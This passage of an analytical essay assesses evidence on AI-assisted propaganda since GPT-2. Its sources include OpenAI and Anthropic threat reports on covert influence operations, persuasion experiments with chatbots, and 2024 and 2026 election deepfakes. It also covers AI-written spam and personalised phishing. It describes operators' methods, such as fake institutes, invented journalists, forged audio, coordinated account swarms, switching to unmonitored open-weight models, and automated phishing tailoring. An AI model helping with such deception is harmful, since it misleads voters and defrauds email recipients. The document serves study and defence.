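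STORM-2035, which OpenAI had banned the previous August, returned with separate accounts posing as residents of Scotland, Ireland, the United States and Venezuela. OpenAI found no likes on typical tweets and no case of real users sharing them. A successful campaign needs other people to do some of the spreading, but this operation could gain more views only by posting more tweets. At 250 views a tweet, it would need 10,000 tweets to collect 2.5 million views.

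The operators also used the model for office work. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT draft a performance review that described how they set up and maintained their accounts, and the marketing company behind High Five had it write sales pitches. These documents had no effect on the operations' audiences but were very useful to OpenAI's investigators.

### False fronts in 2026

The lowest and highest ratings on record both appear in OpenAI's reports from 2026. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese groups that posted comments and cartoons about American technology policy. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. Although both groups used much better models than propagandists had in 2024, they were rated Category 1, with little or no observable engagement on most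 of their posts.

The more successful operations worked to look like institutions. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli "expert community" whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, whose *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute.

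The operators had ChatGPT write posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that a Russian was behind them, but it did not write the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. One report referred to a German government as the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests that someone had machine-translated a Russian text. A model could have written original articles at almost no cost, but the operators evidently preferred stolen scholarship, which came with the authority of real academics. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3 because its social media posts got few views but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

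The first Category 5 rating appeared on 8 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. A Russian group that OpenAI called Dark Clark was trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The group appeared to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform whose head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The centre did have real employees in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they wrote much of what the centre published and did their research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians.

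The high rating is based on a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

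The group also circulated fake audio recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

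The operation was serious, but the language model was not central to it. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to prepare forged documents and scripts for audio recordings, Antoniuk reports, though NPR describes fake material as a minority of the work. Without ChatGPT, the paperwork would have taken longer and some of the forgeries might have been worse, but a Russian intelligence officer could have written a false letter to schools in Lima in 1985. The group resembled the trolls who hired American journalists for their fake news outlet in 2020. Six years later, with far better models available, Russian operators were still recruiting unwitting people to write for them. People can interview experts and attend conferences, which makes a fake institute look real.

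### Articles that got past editors

The Iranian operation in the same report depended much more on machine-written text. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. At least 21 of them, by four of the fake journalists, appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British website. Some articles didn't need an editor's approval, because one of the seven posted on Daily Kos, an American site that lets anyone publish in its community section.

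OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. The same people used the same models to generate batches of social media comments on the same general subject, and OpenAI rated those Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles travelled further because they appeared in publications that already had readers (one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers), while the comments came from accounts that nobody followed. OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years.

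That fits the view that distribution matters more than text, but it also shows that better text can help a propagandist get published, since an editor will probably reject an awkward or copied article. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have found this harder a few years earlier. The Iranian operation is the best example so far of a language model bringing propaganda to a real audience. That audience may have been small, because Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

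Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make parts of the work easier. The Iranian case is useful support for the view that the 2019 fear was correct but early, while the Russian case is weak support, despite its higher rating. Neither resembles the mass automated posting that OpenAI warned about. The operators who came closest, with bulk comments on tariffs or Philippine politics, reached almost nobody.

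### What other companies saw

Findings from platforms, which can see an operation's accounts and followers, mostly agree with those from AI companies, which can see its prompts. Meta wrote in its threat report for the second quarter of 2024 that generative AI had given influence operations only incremental gains in productivity and content, and had not stopped the company from finding them. Meta was the first to find Stop News, and counted 2,100 followers in total for the operation's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

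Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of influence operators' use of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Like the operators who used OpenAI's models, they wanted help with research, translation and adapting messages to local audiences as well as with writing.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, described a more advanced use in March 2025. A commercial operator ran networks of fake people for several clients, and used Claude to write their comments and decide when each account should like, share or comment on a real user's post. Claude was therefore doing part of the work of managing accounts, which Musser's estimate of costs left out. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral.

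OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October edition of its threat report, identified this operator as the group behind A2Z, which OpenAI had banned in June 2024. The accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting during that summer's elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Some started again in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from an AI model that was not OpenAI's. The ban therefore interrupted the group's posting for a few months.

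Cooperation between companies fills some of the gaps. In August 2024, Microsoft published a list of websites belonging to STORM-2035, which OpenAI used to find the group's ChatGPT accounts. Those accounts led OpenAI to posts on X and Instagram. Meta then connected the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign it had removed in 2021. No one had publicly linked the two operations before.

### Operations the companies could not see

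These reports are much better evidence than anything available about GPT-2. Once OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, no company had a record of what people asked the model to write. But the same is true of newer models with open weights, and a threat report from OpenAI or Anthropic can describe only the operators who chose to use a service the company monitored.

Some operators have clearly switched to other tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that Stop News returned in 2025 and tried to make videos with other companies' tools. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic had seen surveillance operators switch to open-source models when its safeguards became too much trouble, and that Mali's government eventually ran its surveillance platform locally on other models.

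China's security services may prefer Chinese open-weight models that they can run themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan "cyber special operations", including one against Japan's prime minister. In June OpenAI said that the strategy behind these operations emphasised such models. It could not explain why two Chinese groups had used an American model to criticise American AI. Those groups may have been exceptions, in which case the main Chinese effort could be larger, more skilful or both. Platforms could still catch its accounts, but often would not learn that a model had written the posts.

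The operations that companies catch are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Suppose ten out of 100 operations reach a large audience, and the people running those ten are more careful. If companies catch 30% of the unsuccessful operations but only 10% of the successful ones, they will report 27 failures and one success. Successes would then be less than 4% of reported operations, compared with 10% of all operations. The bias could also run the other way, because a story that spreads widely attracts journalists and researchers. If that raised the chance of catching a successful operation to 60%, there would be six successes among 33 reported cases, or about 18%.

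Both effects probably exist. Outsiders supplied several of OpenAI's leads, so visible activity does help detection. Meta supplied one for Uncle Spam, and researchers at Clemson University supplied one for the Rwandan comments, as OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) explains. Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found and do not represent typical misuse. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how common such operations are.

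Early bans also lower the ratings. OpenAI stopped STOIC's comments about the Indian election less than 24 hours after they began, and it thought Sneer Review was in its infancy when it intervened. A low rating for an operation that lasted a day is evidence that the defence worked or that the operators were unlucky, but it is little evidence of what they would have achieved in a year. This caveat applies less to Spamouflage and Doppelganger, which were already well known before OpenAI acted and still had no substantial audience.

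Ratings of successful operations have a different weakness. The best information often comes from the operators themselves. Dark Clark's reports to its superiors took credit for events it had nothing to do with. OpenAI checked the claims against press coverage, but a matching news story may have had another cause. Private deception is even harder to check. OpenAI could not find out whether VAGue Focus had sent a US senator the letter it drafted, or whether anyone it approached for information had supplied it.

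AI companies also have an interest in what they report. In the subtitle of its first report, OpenAI announced "no significant audience increase due to our services". Such a finding, like a low rating, helps the company by suggesting that its product is fairly harmless and its safety team effective. But companies can also gain from making a threat look large. OpenAI's June 2026 report devoted 14 pages to two Category 1 operations, which it presented as attacks on "democratic AI". One attacked the data centres that OpenAI's business depends on, and the report connected the other to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI itself.

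The facts in these reports are more reliable than the framing, partly because outsiders can check many of them. Journalists found the articles by the invented Iranian writers and the Peruvian report about the school event. OpenAI also had no obvious commercial reason to announce its first Category 5 operation, although the announcement was less awkward because OpenAI found that the operators had used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork.

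## Whether machine-written propaganda reached and persuaded people

A Breakout Scale rating does not show whether an operation's material changed any reader's mind. Researchers have mostly measured persuasion in surveys, by giving people machine-written text and then asking for their opinions. Because the researchers recruit the readers, these experiments are evidence about *e*, the effect of each text that someone reads, but not about *r*, the share of texts that reach anybody.

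### GPT-3 against real propaganda

CSET's 2021 survey showed that GPT-3's arguments could move opinion, but did not compare them with a human propagandist's. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. The articles were 151 to 308 words long, and few Americans had probably thought much about most of their claims. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border, and another claimed that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

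For each subject, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of the style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles per subject. The researchers rejected drafts only for being too long or too short.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took a survey about the main claims of six articles, each on a different subject. Each respondent said how far they agreed with the claims of four of the articles without reading anything about those subjects. They then read an article on each of the other two subjects and said how far they agreed with those claims as well.

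| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| The 16 GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles after a fluent English speaker improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles per subject, with the improved prompt | 52.7% |

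Average agreement among readers of GPT-3's unselected articles was 43.5%, slightly lower than among readers of the originals. When the researchers removed two articles that had failed to make the intended claim, the average rose to 45.6%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. That rise implies that agreement was about 19 points lower among readers of those two articles than among readers of the others. This gap is nearly the whole effect of reading a GPT-3 article, so the two must have persuaded almost no one, while the rest were about as persuasive as professional writing.

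The 52.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the best article on each subject by how many respondents it had persuaded. Some of those articles probably did well by luck, and a propagandist without a survey would have to guess which articles were best. The originals did not benefit from this selection, because there was only one per subject.

As in CSET's survey, respondents gave their opinions straight after reading. Some may have accepted the Saudi promise as news without changing any political view. But in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that machine-written text also shifted attitudes on familiar disputes, including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax, in three experiments with 4,829 participants.

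*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The DCWeekly experiment in *Generative propaganda* had a similar result with articles from a working propaganda site. Replacing a human writer with a model of GPT-3's ability therefore leaves *e* roughly unchanged, and any extra harm has to come from publishing more or reaching more people.

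### Persuasion at GPT-2's size

GPT-3 was far larger than the model that OpenAI withheld. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much a model's size affects its persuasiveness. They tested 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each of the 25,982 Americans surveyed read one of these messages, except for a control group that read nothing and a small group that read messages written by people.

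A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models did better, and the difference in effect between models with *N*₁ and *N*₂ parameters was roughly

1.26 × ln(*N*₁/*N*₂)

Ten times as many parameters therefore added about 2.9 points. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that the two largest models had 300 billion. The formula gives a difference of 6.7 points between those sizes, which is more than the effect of an average message. By this estimate, a model of GPT-2's size would have been much less persuasive than the best models of 2024.

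An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the formula did. Persuasiveness rose with size among the small models, then levelled off. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the two largest, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human authors. If the curve holds beyond the sizes tested, a model with 3 trillion parameters would score less than one point higher than one with 300 billion. Most of the improvement came below 7 billion parameters, and the full GPT-2 is well within that range.

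Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because their messages were more coherent. The researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, while the largest models scored all three. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. Message length and the use of emotional and moral language did not explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), described the smallest model's messages as off-topic and incoherent.

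However, the researchers did not assign coherence at random, so larger models may have had some other advantage that tends to accompany coherence. Hackenburg and colleagues recommended treating the explanation as tentative.

If they are right, curation would have removed much of GPT-2's handicap. Suppose a coherent message moves opinion by 8 points and an incoherent one has no effect. A model that is coherent half the time averages 4 points, but someone who discards the failures gets the full 8 by reading an average of two drafts per message. The small model then takes more labour but is just as persuasive. GPT-3's two failed articles fit this account, and Weiss's success with the smallest GPT-2 shows that a person could collect a large stock of coherent short texts in a day of reading. GPT-2 may therefore have been able to write persuasive propaganda, but without supervision many of its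 posts would have been wasted.

GPT-2 was probably less persuasive than a 2024 model of the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained their smaller models to follow instructions, using 10,000 examples from a collection built with GPT-4, which did not exist in 2019. GPT-2 as released only continued a passage and could not reliably obey a request to argue for one side. This may partly explain why Kreps and colleagues found that its news stories did little to change views on policy.

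### What conversation adds

Someone writing an article has to guess which doubts readers will have. In a conversation with a model, a person can object that sanctions would hurt ordinary people, or that a candidate broke an earlier promise, and the model can respond to that objection. It can also keep supplying evidence as long as the person keeps asking.

Two studies published in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature, measured how well language models persuade people. The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), first appeared as a preprint that July. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had not talked to a persuasive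 model. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation.

A conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, moved opinion by about 10 points, and a message written by the model moved it by about 7. The advantage of conversation over a written message was slightly larger with the newer GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points. Few earlier experiments on written propaganda had checked whether their effects lasted.

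*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the Nature study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed that candidate moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts the shift towards Harris among likely Trump voters at 3.9 points. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that voters in Canada and Poland also moved towards the candidate they liked less.

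In Massachusetts, the effect was above 10 points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people had probably thought far more about Trump than about psychedelics, so the models had the least effect where voters' opinions were likely to be firmest. This pattern helps explain why Goldstein and colleagues got such large effects with obscure claims about Syria.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they say changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures measure different things. A voter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 has moved 4 points but will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

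The models' main advantage seems to have been how much evidence they could produce. In the Science study, models told to use facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, which is weak support for the fear that models will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal information.

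The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason they persuaded people.

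Small models could also be made more persuasive. The researchers had an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method resembles human curation with a model choosing instead of a person, though the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

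Other results make the advantage of conversation less certain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, although the Science study was large enough to detect differences that smaller experiments could miss. A chatbot also loses persuasive power when people believe it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which tested conversations about economic misconceptions. A covert operator would hide any bias and pass the model off as a person. This need not weaken it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations made people less attached to conspiracy theories even when they took the AI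 for a human. (That result also shows that the same ability can correct false beliefs.)

By June 2026 models could out-persuade experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. This is the best laboratory evidence that the 2019 fear was correct but early, since the effect comes from an ability GPT-2 lacked. The Science study did include a chatbot only slightly larger than the full GPT-2, Qwen1.5-1.8B, but its developers trained it on about 2.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text amount to something like 10 billion.

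### From paid participants to real audiences

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Those in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge could have made them warier than a target on social media, but they also gave the model several minutes of attention that a propagandist would have to win. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention perhaps the most important limit on persuasion by AI. The long, evidence-filled conversations that worked best in their study may be the hardest to have with people who are busy with other things.

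Suppose a propaganda operation gets 10,000 people in an electorate of 10 million to talk to its chatbot for nine minutes, and a month later each is still 4 points closer to its position. Average opinion in the electorate will have moved by 0.004 points. To move it by one point, the operation would need conversations with 2.5 million people, even if its opponents did nothing in reply.

Propagandists have less trouble reaching people through chatbots they already use. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a foundation for American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Propagandists can try to influence the sources the models use, though they don't control the answers. Consultants already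 advise candidates on how to do this openly.

The best study of how a real audience responded to propaganda in ordinary social media posts concerns posts written by people, not machines. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans with data on what had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election, so they could compare respondents' exposure to the Russian accounts with changes in their answers during the campaign.

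1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. Exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans, most of whom needed little persuasion to vote for Trump. Posts from American politicians and news organisations far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

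If a language model had written ten times as many posts for the same accounts, most of the extra posts would have gone to the same few people. They would have helped only if the operators could also reach new readers. But the study covered only Twitter, so it can't show what the agency achieved on Facebook or Instagram, nor did it test the effect of the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats. It also compared people who differed in many ways besides their exposure, although their earlier survey answers helped account for those differences.

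### The elections of 2024

The 2024 elections were the first big test after capable language models became widely available. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

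In each of the 39 deceptive cases, producing the same content without AI would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most. In the best-known case, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A voice impersonator could have recorded the message. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording with AI needed only 20 minutes and one dollar. AI did save money, but a few hundred dollars would not have stopped a political consultant who wanted the call made.

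Older methods were also more common than AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, which found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down video or crude edits, used seven times as often as AI. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said AI had not driven either of two major false stories from the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's response to hurricanes.

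Kapoor and Narayanan list the alarm over GPT-2 as the first in a series of failed predictions that a new AI tool would unleash a wave of misinformation. Their evidence is stronger against the predictions about images and voices than against the one about text, because a fake recording of the president attracts reporters, while a machine-written article that looks like any other may never enter a database. They acknowledge that the small number of cases could mean that the database had many gaps. They also compare the cost of fakes made with and without AI one fake at a time, but hiring people to hold a million conversations would cost far more than hiring an impersonator for one recording.

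Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), their report after the US election, they found no evidence that such content had measurably changed the result, but cautioned that there was too little data on how voters had responded to rule out an effect. They were more concerned about damage to public debate, because AI content had amplified other false claims and some people had begun to doubt genuine material.

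### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 during the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua. The project considered its figure almost certainly too low. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards with slogans celebrating terrorism. The advertisements averaged over $600,000 each, and since AI images cost very little to make, campaigns must have spent nearly all of that on showing them to people.

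After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Texas Senate race. Republican strategists, whose party had suffered heavy losses, said that campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

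Talarico's victory is weak evidence about the effect of the fakes, because nobody knows how large his margin would have been without them. If a fake had lost him two points, nobody would have noticed in a year when his party did well. The fakes were also mostly open campaign advertisements with pictures and voices, so they are poor evidence about covert text. Days before the vote, researchers and policy experts met at Georgetown University to discuss AI and elections, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open. One month after the election, no published study has measured how machine-written text affected voters' choices.

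There was also less official monitoring than in 2024. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would be largely absent on election day. In every federal election since 2018, the agency had run a centre for sharing warnings with state and local officials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reports that the government had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation more generally. The absence of a known foreign success in 2026 is therefore less reassuring than it would have been in 2024. The Iranian articles had been appearing in real publications for more than a year before OpenAI exposed them in October.

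### Harms that these studies could miss

Most of the evidence so far concerns a single message, conversation or election. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that the greater danger lies in swarms of AI-run accounts working together. Each account would have its own personality and a memory of past conversations. The accounts would join existing communities, share which messages worked, and adjust their behaviour with little human supervision.

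A swarm could influence people without winning an argument, because people often judge what is normal or reasonable by what others around them seem to think. They also give more weight to an opinion when many people appear to have reached it independently. If one operator controls 60 of the 100 active accounts on a local forum, the people behind the other 40 may conclude that most of their neighbours hold a view that hardly any of them do. A survey that shows each participant a single message cannot measure this effect. The operator could also use the swarm to harass opponents, or to fill the web with text in the hope that future language models would learn from it.

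Parts of this argument have good support. Models can write convincingly as many different people and persuade in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The commercial operator that Anthropic exposed in 2025 also let a model decide when its fake accounts should like or share a post.

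The paper's argument is weakest on whether a swarm would survive and find an audience. Fox8's accounts were exposed because they behaved alike, and the fake accounts in OpenAI's reports mostly interacted with each other. Schroeder and colleagues expect better agents to avoid such patterns by varying their behavior. That is plausible, but platforms do not rely on posts alone to find fake accounts, and a new account has to earn a community's trust before it can exploit it. As of December 2026, there is no public case of such a swarm changing opinion in a real community. The paper is a reasoned warning about what could happen, but it is weak evidence that the fear of 2019 has already come true.

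A slow loss of trust is harder to assess. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worries that voters would doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes. Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing embarrassing recordings as AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this problem, known as the liar's dividend, is a real danger. Chatbots are little help in checking what is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

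OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that the public would become more sceptical of what it read online, but scepticism also leads people to reject true stories. If a person reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and becomes 10 percentage points less likely to believe each of them, they will on average reject 9.5 more true stories and 0.5 more false ones. Trust in news and government was already falling in many countries before language models existed, and none of the studies described here separates the models' contribution from older causes.

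Small effects on votes could also escape detection. For a survey that divides people into two equal groups and has an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in the share who vote a certain way, each group needs roughly

*n* = 4/*d*²

people when the vote is close to evenly split. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 40,000 people in each group. A simple comparison of 750 exposed and 750 unexposed people, about as many as Eady and colleagues had in total, would reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. Their repeated questioning of the same people improved on this, but it could not have made a one-point effect easy to find, and one point is enough to decide a close election.

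This is a fair reason not to claim that propaganda has no effect, but it doesn't justify assuming a one-point effect. If only 5% of voters see a campaign, it has to change the vote of one in five of them to move the total by one point. That is far more than advertising achieves, and it is hard to reconcile with an audience of mostly committed supporters.

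## Harms that OpenAI ranked low or did not foresee

Language models may have done more damage outside politics than in it. Clark ranked low-grade content made for money as probably the most disruptive use, but OpenAI's list did not include it. He did not consider it malicious and saw it as a result of how people earn money online.

He also explained why the misuses OpenAI had listed took so long to appear. OpenAI's staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, so they imagined abusers as skilled and well funded as themselves, and few such groups exist. Much of the actual misuse came from people who needed a tool that was far easier to use, and it grew once they could type a request into ChatGPT. Fake images had similarly become more common after simple websites for making them appeared.

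OpenAI partly foresaw this. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse a language model, just as an app had let them make fake videos. They found it hard to predict when this would happen. OpenAI released such an interface three years later.

Clark gave no figures for any of these harms. Some now exist, but they vary a great deal in quality.

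### Spam and phishing

The best measurements are of email. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. Columbia Engineering reports that AI now writes more than half of spam. The researchers estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment.

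The researchers could not know whether a person or a model wrote any particular email, so they assumed that people wrote every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and used those emails to measure their detectors' false alarm rate. After the release, the share of emails flagged as machine-written rose steadily. This is good evidence that spammers took up language models after ChatGPT, but it can't show that they had ignored GPT-2, because any spam written with GPT-2 would have been counted as human.

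AI can write a large share of spam without doing much harm. The study's lead author, Hao, said attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. Better grammar does no harm in an email that lands in the junk folder. Varied wording can matter more, since filters look for repeated text. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, one group used OpenAI's technology to write a unique message for each recipient and reached more than 80,000 websites in four months.

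GPT-2 could have given spammers varied text, as Weiss showed by submitting 1,001 Medicaid comments that it wrote. But most spammers seem to have wanted a tool that would correct a clumsy email on request, which GPT-2 could not do reliably.

Phishing is more dangerous when the attacker knows something about the target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites a Barracuda estimate that tailored emails make up only 0.1% of phishing but play a part in 66% of data breaches. To test whether language models could do the tailoring, the researchers sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. A program searched the web for each recipient's email address and downloaded the top five results. Language models then picked out facts about the recipient, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message.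 The researchers ran all the models on their own machines, as a criminal trying to avoid a company's monitoring would.

Recipients clicked the link in 3.9% of generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for emails personalised by a person.

The model was much worse at this than a person, but it cost only about three cents an email. A thousand of its emails would cost $30 and produce 61 more clicks than generic ones, or about 50 cents per extra click. If a worker on $12 an hour spent ten minutes on each email, a thousand would cost $2,000 and produce 203 extra clicks, or nearly $10 per extra click. Someone who clicks may not go on to give up a password, and staff at a bank might be warier than people at a university. Still, the model clearly made tailored phishing affordable on a new scale.

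GPT-2 probably could not have done the same job. For generic phishing, a model's writing gave no advantage over a message that a criminal could copy. The personalised emails required a model that could find the right person in a staff directory and follow instructions about what to write. The researchers' models also processed up to 4,096 tokens of web text at a time, whereas GPT-2 could handle 1,024. OpenAI was right to name phishing as a harm, but it did so several years before language models could add much to it.

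### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives separate figures for AI-related crime reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which the FBI had never done before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. About 22,000 of the year's million complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4%.

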